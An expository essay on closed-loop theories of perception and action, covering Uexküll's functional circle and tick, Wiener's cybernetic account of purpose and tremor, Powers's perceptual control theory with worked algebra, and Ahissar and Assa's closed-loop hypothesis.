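# Perception as a closed loop of movement and sensation: Uexküll, Wiener, Powers and perceptual control theory

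## Feedback, controlled inputs and three different claims

Closed-loop accounts treat perception as a circular process in which an animal's movements change what its senses deliver, and those changes alter its movements in turn. In the more familiar account, perception begins at the sense organs and ends with a pattern of activity in the brain. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll described circles of this kind between animals and their surroundings in the early twentieth century. In the 1940s the mathematician Norbert Wiener connected them with the engineering of self-correcting machines. William T. Powers, who came to psychology from physics and engineering, built on Wiener's work to develop a theory that organisms behave in order to control what they perceive. More recently, the neurobiologist Ehud Ahissar has proposed that perceiving an object means bringing it into a loop of movement and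 sensation that then settles. Their claims differ, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

### The loop and its parts

Suppose someone comes home to an unlit hallway and feels for the light switch. The hand meets plaster and slides along it until the fingertips run into the edge of a plastic plate. The skin dents, and the hand stops sliding sideways and follows the edge to the switch. The fingers had to move to find the edge, and the hand would have slid past if they had not felt it.

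FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary for a control engineering textbook, defines feedback as the connection of two or more changing systems so that each influences the other. The loop is closed if the connections form a cycle and open if the cycle is broken. Ahissar and Assa (2016), in *Perception as a closed-loop convergence process*, draw the same distinction in terms of signals. In a closed loop every signal eventually affects its own source, and in an open loop it cannot. The hand in the hallway is part of a closed loop. The loop would have been open if the person had memorised the position of the switch and swung the hand there in one go, ignoring whatever the fingers met on the way. The movement would still have produced sensations, but they would not have affected the movement.

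Brains contain loops at every level, but these alone do not make perception a closed-loop process. For Ahissar and Assa, an account of perception is open-loop if the process it describes starts at the sense organ and ends in the brain, however many internal loops the signals pass through. An account is closed-loop only if the whole chain, including the sense organ, forms a loop. Experimenters often break that loop on purpose. *Context-dependence of deterministic and nondeterministic contributions to closed-loop steering control* points out that in classic studies the experimenter controls the stimulus, so the animal's movements do not change it. This gives clean measurements, but the conclusions may not hold for an animal that is free to move.

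The drag of plaster under a sliding fingertip is reafference, sensory change caused by one's own movement. A moth landing on the finger produces exafference, sensory change caused by the world. The terms come from the physiologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt. Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, add that the terms distinguish sensory events by their cause, not types of receptor. The same touch receptor responds when the finger runs into the plate, which is reafference, and when a loose plate drops onto the finger, which is exafference. A given movement across a given surface tends to produce the same reafference, and the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë call this kind of regularity a sensorimotor contingency.

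A person feeling for a light switch in the dark moves and senses with the same hand. Ahissar and Assa call this a motor-sensory-motor loop, or MSM-loop. Such a loop moves and senses one organ, such as a whisker, an eye or a hand, and information flows from that organ through the brain and back to it. They distinguish it from an arc that senses with one organ and moves another. When the hall light is on, the eyes find the switch and the hand goes to it, which is an arc from eye to hand. The person may well watch the hand approach and correct its course, which closes the loop but doesn't make it an MSM-loop. Ahissar and Assa leave such cases out of their hypothesis. Powers's theory covers them because it doesn't require the same organ to act and sense.

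Ahissar and Assa use the term "re-afferent" differently from Jékely and colleagues. For Ahissar and Assa, re-afferent loops monitor the state of the sense organ itself and are always closed. Ex-afferent loops have receptors that respond only when the organ interacts with something outside, so they stay open until that happens. A finger that slides into the plate therefore produces reafference by Jékely and colleagues' definition, but the signal travels around what Ahissar and Assa would call an ex-afferent loop.

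A closed loop regulates something only if it has negative feedback, meaning that its action reduces the difference between a sensed value and a wanted one. The person in the hallway has to press hard enough to feel the wall, but not so hard that the finger sticks. The pressure of the fingertip is then a controlled variable, a quantity that the person's actions keep near some value despite outside influences. Those influences, such as a bulge in the plaster or a bag strap that tugs at the arm, are called disturbances.

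*A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (Powers, Clark and McFarland, 1960) described the parts of such a system. An input device turns the controlled variable into a signal. The paper called this the feedback signal, and Powers's later theory calls it the perceptual signal, whether or not the organism is conscious of it. A comparator subtracts this signal from a reference signal, which sets the reference value, the level at which the system keeps what it senses. The difference, called the error, drives the output, here the push of the arm muscles, which acts on the controlled variable through the environment. Gain is the amount of output per unit of error. The system needs only the pressure and the reference value, so it does not have to detect the bulge or the bag strap as such.

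### Why the input holds still while the output varies

A little algebra shows what this arrangement does once it has settled. Let *p* be the perceptual signal for fingertip pressure, *r* the reference value, *o* the push of the muscles and *d* the sum of every other force on the finger, positive if it presses the finger into the wall and negative if it pulls the finger away. With everything in the same units, two equations describe the loop:

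p = o + d

o = G(r − p)

The sensed pressure is the sum of the person's own push and the disturbance, and the push equals the gain *G* times the error. Each equation contains a quantity that the other one determines, so they have to hold together. Putting the second into the first gives p = Gr − Gp + d. Collecting the terms in *p* gives p(1 + G) = Gr + d, and therefore

p = (Gr + d)/(1 + G)

Subtracting *d* gives the output, o = G(r − d)/(1 + G). The table shows the results of both formulas for a reference value of 10 and two disturbances, in a system that does nothing and in systems with gains of 50 and 100.

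| Gain G | Disturbance d | Perceptual signal p | Error r − p | Output o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | −20 | −20 | 30 | 0 |
| 50 | 5 | 9.90 | 0.10 | 4.90 |
| 50 | −20 | 9.41 | 0.59 | 29.4 |
| 100 | 5 | 9.95 | 0.05 | 4.95 |
| 100 | −20 | 9.70 | 0.30 | 29.7 |

At a gain of 50, a 25-unit change in the disturbance moves the perceptual signal by only about half a unit. The output offsets the rest, rising from 4.90 to 29.4. An observer who recorded only the muscles would see effort vary sixfold for no obvious reason, while one who recorded only the pressure would see almost no change.

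Doubling the gain barely changes the output but roughly halves the error, as Powers (1989) points out in *Living Control Systems*, a collection of his papers. As the gain grows, the output approaches r − d, so it depends on the reference value and the disturbance, and hardly at all on how sensitive the system is.

The error in this loop cannot quite vanish unless the disturbance happens to equal the reference value and the muscles have nothing to do. Powers and colleagues explain that the remaining error is just large enough to keep the output at the level that balances the disturbance. FBSwiki makes the same point about the simplest engineering controllers, whose action is proportional to the error. To remove the remaining error, engineers add an integral term, which keeps building up the output for as long as any error persists.

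The two equations are deliberately simplified. In 1978 Powers worked out a more general version that allowed curved as well as straight-line relations and did not assume at the start that the organism controls anything. He sorted the cases by loop gain, the product of all the amplification factors around the loop, which is −50 in the hallway example. If the loop gain is zero, the system's output has no effect on its input, and the old scheme of stimulus and response applies. If it is positive, the output adds to each disturbance. At 0.9 the output contributes nine times the disturbance's own effect, and at 1 or above the loop never settles. If the loop gain is large and negative, the output almost cancels the disturbance, so the input stays near its undisturbed value. Powers estimated a typical minimum of about −30 for the people in his experiments, which means that treating the cancellation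 as perfect introduces an error of about 3 per cent.

All of this describes a loop that has settled into a steady state. Powers and colleagues say they ignore what happens while it settles, which takes less than a tenth of a second in some human systems and minutes or even days in others. The algebra therefore leaves out the fact that real loops contain delays, and that a loop with high gain and a long delay can overshoot and oscillate.

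### Three claims

Writers use the same vocabulary of loops for three claims and often confuse them. The first, which might be called the movement claim, is that what an animal perceives depends on how its sense organ moves. The steering claim adds that normal perception occurs only if sensation also guides that movement while it is under way. The control claim is that organisms act to keep their perceptions at reference values. The first two claims are about how perception works, and the third is about what behaviour does.

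*Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017) illustrates control with a person who turns the hot tap to keep a shower comfortable while other people in the building draw on the supply. The water temperature is a controlled variable and the loop is closed, but the skin that feels the warmth need not move, and the hand on the tap is not the sense organ. The control claim can therefore be true of showers without settling whether eyes or whiskers have to move to perceive.

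Evidence for the movement claim has to show that perception suffers when the organ's own movement is missing. Rat whiskers give good reason to expect that it would. A whisker bends when it touches a post, but Ahissar and Assa describe how posts in different places can bend it by the same amount. The post's position can be determined only by combining the bend with the angle through which the whisker has turned. This shows that the movement carries information the animal could use, but not that the animal depends on it. To test for dependence, they propose paralysing the sense organ while leaving the flow of sensation intact, or replacing a lasting stimulus with brief flashes that add up to the same total time. If perception were unimpaired, the movement claim would fail for that sense. The tests have to compare how much a person perceives, because nearly every theory allows for some perception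 from a flash, and so a person's ability to recognise a flashed picture does not refute the claim.

The steering claim is harder to test because the experimenter must remove only the influence of sensation on movement while the sense organ keeps moving. Ahissar and Assa suggest recording the path of a sense organ while the subject explores freely, and later moving the organ along the same path. They also suggest letting the motion of one hand determine what the other hand feels, or interrupting the nerve pathways that run from sensory to motor areas. If the steering claim is right, perception should get worse in each case, but if movement matters and steering does not, it should not get worse. However, moving someone's finger for them also removes the person's own motor commands, and that loss could explain a poor result. Asking people to follow a set path themselves avoids this problem but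 gives them a second task to attend to.

If a recording shows that the path of a whisker or an eye depends on what it met a moment earlier, then the return link from sensation to movement exists and is in use. But the animal might use that link only to keep its eyes on target or its whiskers out of harm, and perceive perfectly well without it. To show that perception needs the link, researchers have to interfere with it.

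Evidence for the control claim comes from pushing on the variable. Powers imagines a soldier at attention with one arm hanging straight down. A sideways force of one kilogram should lift a slack arm about 30 degrees from the vertical. If the arm moves only one degree, something is opposing the push, and the arm's position is a good candidate for a controlled variable. If it swings out to 30 degrees, the guess is wrong. Willett and colleagues describe a version with two people, each holding a pen in one end of a knotted rubber band. One of them is told to keep the knot over a dot, and has to answer the other pen's movements with roughly equal and opposite ones. The knot, like *p* in the table, stays almost still, while that person's pen, like *o*, moves all over the board.

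Results like these establish control of one variable at a time. Powers made a much broader claim, writing in 1973 that "to behave is to control perception." Jékely and colleagues make self-caused sensation central to the early evolution of nervous systems, and they cite Powers's idea of behaviour as a means of controlling input. Yet they deny that controlling perception is the function of action, because action has many other biological roles. A disturbance test probably could not settle this disagreement, since it can show what an animal holds steady, but why the animal does so is partly a question about evolution.

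The term "steady state" is confusing because the two theories use it differently. In Powers's loop, the perceptual signal ends up near the same value whatever the disturbance, so the signal alone carries little information about what is happening outside. In Ahissar and Assa's hypothesis, the loop must settle differently for different objects, because the settled state distinguishes one object from another. The two ideas are compatible. In the table, the perceptual signal is almost the same for a push of 5 and a pull of 20, but the output is clearly different, and so is the state of the loop as a whole. Still, showing that a sensed quantity returns to a fixed value is different from showing that a loop settles into a pattern specific to the object.

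There may also be a causal connection between control and movement that neither theory starts from. *Active Sensing Subserves Task-Level Control* argues that sensing movements arise from the feedback control of the task itself, whereas active sensing is commonly described as movement for the purpose of sensing. Many biological sensors adapt, meaning that they respond strongly to change and stop responding to anything constant. An animal that holds perfectly still can therefore lose track of the quantity it needs for its task, and its control of the task can then become unstable. If the paper is right, an animal may move its sense organs just as the movement claim requires without having any goal that concerns sensing.

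## Uexküll's functional circle

The argument that a response acts back on its own stimulus is older than the theory of feedback. In *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), the philosopher John Dewey attacked the view that behaviour consists of reflex arcs, in which a sensation is followed by a process in the brain and then a movement. He used William James's example of a child who reaches for a candle flame. In the usual account, the light is a stimulus and the reach is a response, then the burn is a second stimulus and pulling the hand away is a second response.

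Dewey replied that the episode starts with an act of looking. The child's head and eyes have already moved, and those movements help determine what the child sees. Sight then has to guide the arm as well as start it moving, or the child would reach for anything or nothing. The eyes in turn must stay on the candle, because if they wander, the arm takes up another task. The burn completes this process and changes it, since the child now sees a light that hurts to touch. Dewey therefore wrote that the response is "into" the stimulus, and that the whole is "a circuit, not an arc". His second example was a person who runs from a loud noise. The experience of the noise persists and keeps the person running, and the person runs to change the noise or get rid of it.

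Hershberger (1998), in *Control Systems With A Priori Intentions Register Environmental Disturbances A Posteriori*, suggests that Dewey was arguably asking psychologists to adopt closed-loop control decades before engineers had a developed theory of it. Hershberger, who favours Powers's theory, stresses that the image of the flame moves across the retina at the same moment as the eye moves, so neither movement can have come first and caused the other. This reading fits Dewey's account of sight guiding the arm better than his account of the burn, in which the child learns what a sight means and nothing is brought back to a wanted value. Dewey relied on everyday examples and reported no experiments.

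Felix Lincke, a professor of mechanical engineering in Darmstadt, had already described the missing part in a lecture published in 1879, which *The Information Turn in Modelling People and Society* (Bissell, 2017) quotes. Lincke divided regulating machinery into an indicator for the quantity to be controlled, a modifier such as a valve, a transmission between the two, and a motor to supply the power. He found that the eye, nerves and muscles perform the same functions in the human body. People see and feel the movements they have caused, so they can adjust or stop them. Lincke said that "the difference between the will and the perceived or imagined reality" always directs the activity. In control theory, the will supplies the reference value, the perceived reality is the perceptual signal, and the difference is the error. Lincke also held that voluntary action differs from the working of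 a machine only in degree.

### From cue to action and back

Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944), a biologist from Estonia who led an institute for environmental research in Hamburg, knew the reflex arc well but thought it left out most of what matters about an animal. His *Theoretical Biology* (1926), translated from a German book of 1920, replaces the arc with a circle. Something in the outside world acts on the animal's receptors. In the nervous system, a "mark-organ" arranges the resulting impressions into a cue, and an "action-organ" arranges impulses into an action. The effectors, such as legs or jaws, then act on the thing that supplied the cue. Uexküll gave each kind of interaction with the world its own circle, such as one for enemies.

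Uexküll described what happens at the object more fully in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), a short book for general readers. An animal gives an object a perceptual cue (*Merkmal*) by sensing it and an effect cue (*Wirkmal*) by acting on it. When a person slaps a fly walking on their arm, the tickle of its legs is the perceptual cue and the blow to its body is the effect cue. Because the legs and body belong to one fly, the blow also stops the legs. Uexküll called this link the object's counterstructure. He wrote that "the effect mark extinguishes the perception mark", meaning that the action changes the cue that prompted it.

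An animal's perception world is everything it perceives, and its effect world is everything it does. Together they form a closed unit, which Uexküll called the *Umwelt*. The ordinary German word means "environment", but he used it for only the part of the surroundings that enters into an animal's circles. The surroundings that a human observer describes are just the human Umwelt. In *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, the 1957 translation of the same book, he asks the reader to imagine a soap bubble around each creature in a meadow. If we stepped into the bubble of a worm or a butterfly, many of the meadow's features would disappear.

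For Uexküll, the researcher's first task is to find out which things serve an animal as cues. An experiment can establish this without showing what the animal experiences. Uexküll compared a tick that picks out butyric acid with a gourmet who picks the raisins out of a cake. He was interested only in the fact that the tick registers the acid, not in how it smells to the tick.

Uexküll's account of touch is the closest he came to claiming that perception depends on how the sense organ moves. People with their eyes shut know which way a hand has moved, but only in steps of about two centimetres, so they often fail to make their fingertips meet. The skin also senses where it is touched. Two points of a drawing compass, set more than a centimetre apart, feel separate on the nape of the neck but seem to merge as they move down the back. A hand exploring an object combines these places with the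 steps of its own movement, and Uexküll held that both contribute to the image of the object. He added that rats and cats that have lost their sight move about unhindered as long as they keep their whiskers. He did not describe what someone perceives when the object moves and the hand stays still, which is the comparison needed to support the claim.

*Theoretical Biology* also describes a second, inner circle. In reflexes and instincts, according to Uexküll, the rule that organises an action shows only in the action itself and does not enter into what the animal perceives. In the highest animals, a connection also runs from the action-organ back to the mark-organ inside the central nervous system. The animal's own movements then become cues for it, and it can control them. Uexküll thought this connection also turns objects into implements. People perceive a ladder as something to climb because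 they bring the rule of their own climbing to it.

The inner circle resembles the accounts of self-caused sensation that von Holst and Mittelstaedt tested in 1950, but Uexküll left it unclear what the circle carries. His diagram shows a link within the brain, which could carry a report of the command to move, but in his text, the movements of the limbs enter the mark-organ, which suggests sensations from the limbs. This matters because a link inside the brain would not make perception closed-loop by Ahissar and Assa's definition, whereas the outer circle would.

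### The tick

Uexküll's best-known example is a female tick that has mated and needs mammal's blood before she can lay her eggs. She has no eyes, but her light-sensitive skin guides her up to the tip of a twig, where she waits. When a mammal passes underneath, three functional circles follow one another.

The first cue is butyric acid from the mammal's skin glands, which makes the tick let go and fall. She hits the mammal's hair, and the touch of the hair extinguishes the smell as a cue. Touch now makes her run about until she reaches a bare patch of skin, where warmth extinguishes the touch and becomes the cue to bore in. If she has landed on something cold, she has missed the mammal and has to climb back up and wait again. After her one meal she drops to the ground, lays her eggs and dies.

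Uexküll granted that a physiologist could describe the tick's behavior as three reflexes in a row, but he thought this missed the real problem of why only three of the hundreds of effects that come from a mammal's body become cues for the tick. He answered that a poor Umwelt, one with few cues, makes the tick's actions certain, and that this certainty matters more to the tick than having a rich Umwelt.

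Later research has added more cues to the tick's Umwelt. *Synergistic attraction of Western black-legged ticks, Ixodes pacificus, to CO2* lists carbon dioxide, odorants, body heat, infrared radiation and vibrations among the cues that waiting ticks use to detect a host. Uexküll had called his tick deaf, which is hard to reconcile with a response to vibrations. *Current Knowledge on Chemosensory-Related Candidate Molecules Potentially Involved in Tick Olfaction* describes recordings from Haller's organ, a set of receptors on a tick's front legs. In the European sheep tick, *Ixodes ricinus*, nerve cells there respond to phenols and lactones in the smell of steer wool, and researchers assume that these cells let the tick perceive a host 10 to 15 metres away.

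The role of butyric acid is less settled than its fame suggests. Female blacklegged ticks have moved towards it in Y-shaped test tubes, and the attraction weakened when plant compounds were present. But *Sensing of Volatile Organic Compounds by Haller's Structure in Ixodidae Tick*, a study of *Haemaphysalis darjeeling*, shortlists butyric acid among strong repellents. The two results need not conflict, since the species differ and the second paper recommends tests over a range of concentrations. They do show that the acid does not affect every tick in the same way.

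Uexküll also wrote that ticks have no sense of taste, because in experiments with artificial membranes they drank any liquid that was warm enough. Yet the sheep tick has taste receptors on its front legs. They respond to guanine, xanthine and uric acid in tick faeces, and these substances make the tick stop where it is. The membrane experiments showed only that warmth was enough to start the ticks drinking.

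Uexküll's claim that the tick drops onto its host is also doubtful. Ticks that ambush their hosts wait on vegetation and cling to an animal as it brushes past, and others crawl towards the host. This matters more to the theory than a longer list of smells does. A falling tick can't use what it senses to change course, so the circle is open during the fall. A tick crawling towards a smell changes what it smells with every step and can turn accordingly. The real animal may therefore be a better example of a loop than the one Uexküll described.

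Uexküll's claim that animals respond to a small selection of what surrounds them still holds. But he was wrong that the tick has exactly three cues in a fixed order, a claim he relied on to explain why its actions are so certain.

Uexküll wrote that the Zoological Institute in Rostock had kept ticks alive that had gone eighteen years without food. He cited no publication for this, and his note at this point explains how the female stores sperm until she feeds. Paul Schulze, a zoologist who published on ticks in the 1930s, worked in Rostock, so Uexküll may have got the story from him, but that is a guess.

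The figure of eighteen years without food looks high next to the best modern comparison. Binghamton University's *Ticks survive for 27 years in entomologist's lab* describes a colony of *Argas brumpti*, an East African species, that the biologist Julian Shepherd received in 1976. Some of these ticks survived eight years without food, so eighteen years would be more than double that. According to the broadcaster DW, Shepherd's paper in the *Journal of Medical Entomology* describes the species' lifespan as a record, and very few animals can go for years without eating. *Argas brumpti* is also a soft tick, whereas Uexküll's story fits hard ticks, which belong to a different family. Without records from Rostock, the claim is hearsay. Uexküll used it to argue that time stands still for the waiting tick and that there is no time without a living subject, but the functional circle does not depend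 on it.

### How close the circle comes to feedback control

Hershberger points out that a system needs a loop that runs out into the environment and back to control anything outside itself. The functional circle has such a loop. Uexküll went further than Dewey by explaining how the return path works. The action reaches the cue through the structure of the object.

Uexküll did not give the circle a reference value. A sympathetic reader could supply one, since an animal that flees until it no longer smells an enemy behaves as though its reference value for that smell were zero. But this reading does not fit the tick, because landing on a mammal can hardly reduce the smell of butyric acid, which comes from the mammal's skin. Uexküll therefore used "extinguish" for two different events. The slap removes the tickle, as negative feedback would, but the tick's collision only makes the touch of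 hair the new cue, while the smell is presumably as strong as ever. He also did not say which cue the boring extinguishes in the third circle.

The tick's behaviour includes some correction, but it is coarse. She runs about until she finds a warm patch, and if she lands on something cold, she climbs back up and has to start the whole sequence again. *Theoretical Biology* also describes behaviour as all-or-nothing. When Uexküll wrote that the enemy-circle is "always closed", he meant that even a faint smell or a slight movement starts a complete act of flight or defence. He did not say that the animal flees harder as the enemy gets closer.

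A control system has to vary its actions to hold the sensed quantity steady, as the person in the dark hallway varied the push of the finger. Uexküll, by contrast, expected the tick's actions to be fixed. He wrote that her three cues prescribe her actions so strictly that she can produce only very definite effects. Her behaviour is a chain of triggered acts, each of which exposes her to the next trigger.

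Uexküll's functional circle has no mathematics. Its arrows show what affects what, but they have no quantities attached, so nobody could use them to calculate how large an action should be or whether the loop would settle or oscillate.

Bissell nevertheless makes a case for Uexküll as an early cybernetic thinker. He regards the drawings as what engineers now call signal flow diagrams, with sensors, effectors and feedback in recognisable places, and considers Uexküll's picture of an organism and its environment perhaps the clearest view of a biological feedback system from before the Second World War. Bissell's own warning against reading later ideas into early work applies to this judgement. The diagrams show feedback in the broad sense that effects return to their source, but Lincke's lecture had more of the theory of control because it included the difference that drives the action. So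 did an 1877 work by the physiologist Eduard Pflüger, who argued that the excitation of the optic nerve must itself control the width of the pupil, to keep that excitation at the right level for acute vision.

Uexküll would probably not have welcomed the comparison with machines. In *A Foray*, he attacked the view that an animal is a set of tools for perceiving and acting, joined by a control device. That view fairly describes a control system, but he objected that it leaves out the subject who uses the tools, and he insisted that an operator is at work in the animal's organs. He argued for this partly from how living tissue responds. A bell's clapper produces its effect only if something swings it, whereas a muscle contracts whatever disturbs it, so he concluded that every living cell perceives and acts in its own right. The argument is weak, because a burglar alarm also gives the same response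 to a broken window and a forced door.

Uexküll's earlier book goes further towards vitalism, the view that life depends on something beyond physics and chemistry. In it he treated the rules that organise behaviour as real factors in nature that control the body without belonging to it, and he held that some cases require "super-mechanical" regulation. He likened these rules to the "psychoid" of the biologist Hans Driesch, but refused to infer from them that animals have minds. He wrote that people do not know whether the animal is aware of the rule. Lincke's whole aim had been to compare the body with a machine, and Wiener and his colleagues later described purpose as negative feedback, without needing a factor outside the body.

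Writers in biosemiotics, the study of signs in living things, value a different part of Uexküll's work. They argue that cause and effect cannot fully describe how an animal relates to its Umwelt, because a cue is a sign that has meaning for the animal. Butyric acid, for example, matters to the tick because it stands for a mammal. Uexküll's own emphasis supports them, since he cared much more about why the tick has these cues than about how her actions regulate anything. But he was not purely a philosopher. Rüting, who works at the Uexküll archive in Hamburg, argues that his central aim was to sustain the empirical method in biology. The tick example supports this, since his account could be tested and later experimenters showed that parts of it were wrong.

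Neither reading implies that control theory descended from the functional circle. According to Bissell, later pioneers of cybernetics in Germany and elsewhere did not know much of this early German work.

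## Wiener and the cybernetic account of purpose

Norbert Wiener came to feedback through work on anti-aircraft guns. He recounts in *Cybernetics* (1948) that by 1940 an aeroplane's speed was an appreciable fraction of a shell's, so a gunner had to aim where the plane would be when the shell arrived. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict this position from the plane's recent path. They had some hope because a pilot cannot dodge entirely at will. Too sharp a turn makes the pilot black out or breaks up the plane, and a pilot under fire tends to fall back on training. The predictor was not a success, according to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the present state and an intended one.

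The guns and planes usually had human operators, so Wiener and Bigelow needed to describe human action in the same terms as machinery. Wiener's example is picking up a pencil. A person wills to pick it up without choosing which muscles to contract, and few people could name those muscles. The movement then reduces the remaining distance at each stage, so the nervous system needs a running report of how much distance is left. This report may come from the eyes, but more often it comes from receptors in the muscles and joints.

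### Purpose as negative feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the Harvard Medical School physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth with Wiener and Bigelow, turned this idea into a definition. It defined behaviour as any change in an object, relative to its surroundings, that is detectable from outside. It then divided behaviour in two, divided one of the halves again, and so on. Each question in the table applies only to behaviour that got a "yes" to the question above it.

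| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | A cat chasing a mouse | A bird in soaring flight |
| Can an observer interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | A target-seeking torpedo | A clock |
| Do signals from the goal change the behaviour while it is under way? | A machine that steers by a moving light | A snake striking at a frog |
| Does the behaviour anticipate where the goal will be? | A cat running to where the mouse will be | An amoeba following a source |

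There are also different orders of prediction. The cat has to foresee only the mouse's path, but someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

The third question is the most important to the theory. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour governed by negative feedback, which depends on the difference between the object's present state and the final state that counts as its purpose. Teleology, or explanation by purposes, had been discredited because it seemed to require a cause that comes after its effect. The new definition requires no such cause, since the torpedo turns in response to where the target is now.

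The snake strikes so fast that nerve impulses probably have no time to travel from its eye to its brain and on to its muscles before the strike is over. Uexküll's tick cannot correct its course either once it is falling. The paper is not quite consistent about such cases. It holds that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because some signal from the goal is necessary at some time, but it classes the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback. The snake sees the frog before it strikes, but nothing that happens during the strike can alter it, so the loop is open.

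### Why a hand might overshoot

A steering engine that corrects too abruptly swings the rudder past the right position, then too far back the other way, and may end up oscillating wildly. Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any disease makes people overshoot and oscillate in the same way. He immediately named purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. A patient with this tremor looks well at rest, but when lifting a glass of water swings it more and more widely as it nears the mouth, until the water spills.

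Wiener contrasted this tremor with tabes dorsalis, a late effect of syphilis in which damage to the spinal cord cuts off sensation from the legs. Patients still have strong muscles, but they have to watch the ground and their legs to walk, and they fall when blindfolded. They have lost the returning signal, whereas patients with the tremor still receive it but respond to it out of proportion.

*Cybernetics* calculates how much feedback a loop can have before it becomes unstable. In the simplest case, a pure delay, each movement of the hand causes another after a fixed time, in the opposite direction and λ times as large. If the first swing is 1 centimetre and λ is 0.5, the swings measure 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 centimetres and die away. If λ is 1.5, they measure 1, 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4 centimetres and keep growing. The swings grow once λ exceeds 1, and in this case the length of the delay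 affects only their pace.

Gains of 50 or 100, like those of the finger on the wall, would make such a loop unstable. But muscles and motors also respond gradually. If the loop has one stage that closes a steady fraction of the remaining gap in each moment, or two such stages in a row, and no other delay, it is stable at any gain. With three equal stages, the gain has to stay below 8. (The book prints this limit as 1/8, which is how far from zero Wiener's curve crosses the axis, but his own criterion gives 8.) A real limb has both delays and gradual stages, and the longer the delay, the lower the gain must be to keep it stable.

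An arm has many joints, and Wiener thought that a single feedback could not steady it. He compared it with a ship that steers by gyrocompass. If the compass error sets how fast the rudder turns, this feedback alone cannot stabilise the ship. Engineers therefore add a second loop that measures the rudder's angle and keeps it proportional to the error. Wiener argued that the body's voluntary feedback, which guides a task, likewise relies on postural feedbacks that maintain muscle tone. He used this distinction to separate purpose tremor, which appears only when the patient attempts something, from the tremor of Parkinson's disease, which is typically worst at rest. He noted that some surgeons with Parkinson's operate quite well.

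Wiener called the tremor a "most significant confirmation" of the theory. The theory led two men who were not doctors to ask about the symptom before they knew it existed, which is some evidence in its favor. But the tremor matches the theory only in appearance. The 1943 paper reports no measurement of gain or delay in any patient, and it bases its suggestion about the main function of the cerebellum on the vividness of the analogy. A better test would be to lengthen the delay and see whether the tremor slowed. The simple theory also predicts that an unstable swing will grow forever, which is impossible for an arm. To fix this, Wiener supposed that the gain falls as the swings get larger, so that they settle at a fixed size.

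Even if the explanation is right, it concerns action. The two patients show that a person needs sensation to guide a movement, but not that anyone needs movement to perceive.

### Whose goal is it?

A natural objection is that the goal is the navy's, not the torpedo's, because the designer put it there or the observer reads it in. The 1943 paper invites this objection by defining purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and it concedes that the definition is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless". Taylor, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, criticised the paper on philosophical grounds, though he found it "highly original and provocative". Rosenblueth and Wiener returned to the subject in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950).

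The 1943 paper already had the beginnings of a reply. It distinguishes the purpose for which people build a machine from any purpose in the way the machine works. People build clocks for a purpose, but a clock does not run towards any final state. A gun can serve someone's purpose, but it can also be fired at random. The torpedo is different because reaching a target is part of how it operates. The paper calls the purpose of a person's voluntary act "a physiological fact", on the grounds that the person selects the goal and not the movements.

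The part about machines is strong. A torpedo pushed off course by a current turns back towards its target, whereas a clock set ten minutes fast stays ten minutes fast, and both facts hold whatever an observer thinks. The part about people is weaker, because it starts from the awareness of willing something, and nobody has shown that a torpedo has such awareness. The reply therefore establishes that some machines correct themselves towards an end state, but leaves open whether this counts as purpose.

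Part of the goal also depends on the designer's intentions. A torpedo that steers by sound will chase a noisy decoy as readily as a ship. Its mechanism gives it the goal of reaching the noise, and the ship is the real target only because the navy intends to hit it.

Treating the goal as an object that sends out signals raises a further difficulty. Someone can feel along a dark wall for a light switch that was never there, and an absent switch sends no signals. The goal must then be something in the person, which the sensations from the fingers do not yet match. Wiener's 1948 feedback diagram has a place for such a goal, because its subtractor compares the returning signal with another signal, which Wiener labelled "input". Powers and colleagues later pointed out that this "input" is what they call the reference level.

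### Keeping the image in place

The 1943 paper deals with action and covers little about perception. *Cybernetics* has a chapter on how people recognise a face from the side or a circle seen at an angle, and it begins with movements of the eye. The human eye sees shape and colour best with the fovea, a small area of the retina, while the outer parts are better at detecting motion. When something bright or moving appears at the edge of vision, a reflex feedback turns the eye until the object's image falls on the fovea. Other feedbacks converge the two eyes on the object and focus the lens. If the eyes cannot turn far enough, the head and body move too. People also tend to turn familiar things, such as writing and faces, the right way up.

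Wiener summed up these processes by writing that people bring an object into a standard position, so that its image "varies within as small a range as possible". This helps recognition because the brain has to handle fewer versions of the image. It is also a clear case of control, in which the image's position on the retina is the controlled variable, the fovea marks the reference value, and the muscles do whatever is necessary to move the image onto the fovea.

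The movement also helps because, as the eyes and body bring an object into view, the person sees it from several distances and angles in quick succession. Wiener suggested that the brain could learn to treat these as views of one object because they occur together, through the old principle of association by contiguity. He doubted that this was the whole explanation, since the visual part of the brain seemed to him too specialised for such a general method.

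He therefore added a mechanism inside the brain called group scanning. It runs through possible changes to a figure, such as enlarging or rotating it, and checks at each step whether the result matches a stored pattern closely enough. Pitts and McCulloch describe two related mechanisms in *How We Know Universals*. One averages over all versions of a figure, so that its size no longer matters. The other reduces the figure to one standard version, and their example is the reflex that moves an image to the fovea.

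In his discussion of reading machines for the blind, Wiener separated positioning the text from processing the shapes of the letters. In one design, a column of photocells passes over a line of print and turns each letter into a changing chord. A person or device first has to align the page and follow the line, which Wiener compared with what the eye muscles do in normal sight. The machine then processes the shapes of the letters, using a circuit to correct for the size of the type.

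In this account, movement prepares the image and recognition follows. Turning the eye is a closed loop through the world, but matching shapes starts from the image and ends in the brain. Ahissar and Assa would call the matching open-loop. Wiener gave eye movements an important role in perception but did not claim that perceiving consists of them. He also reported no experiment comparing recognition with and without the movements.

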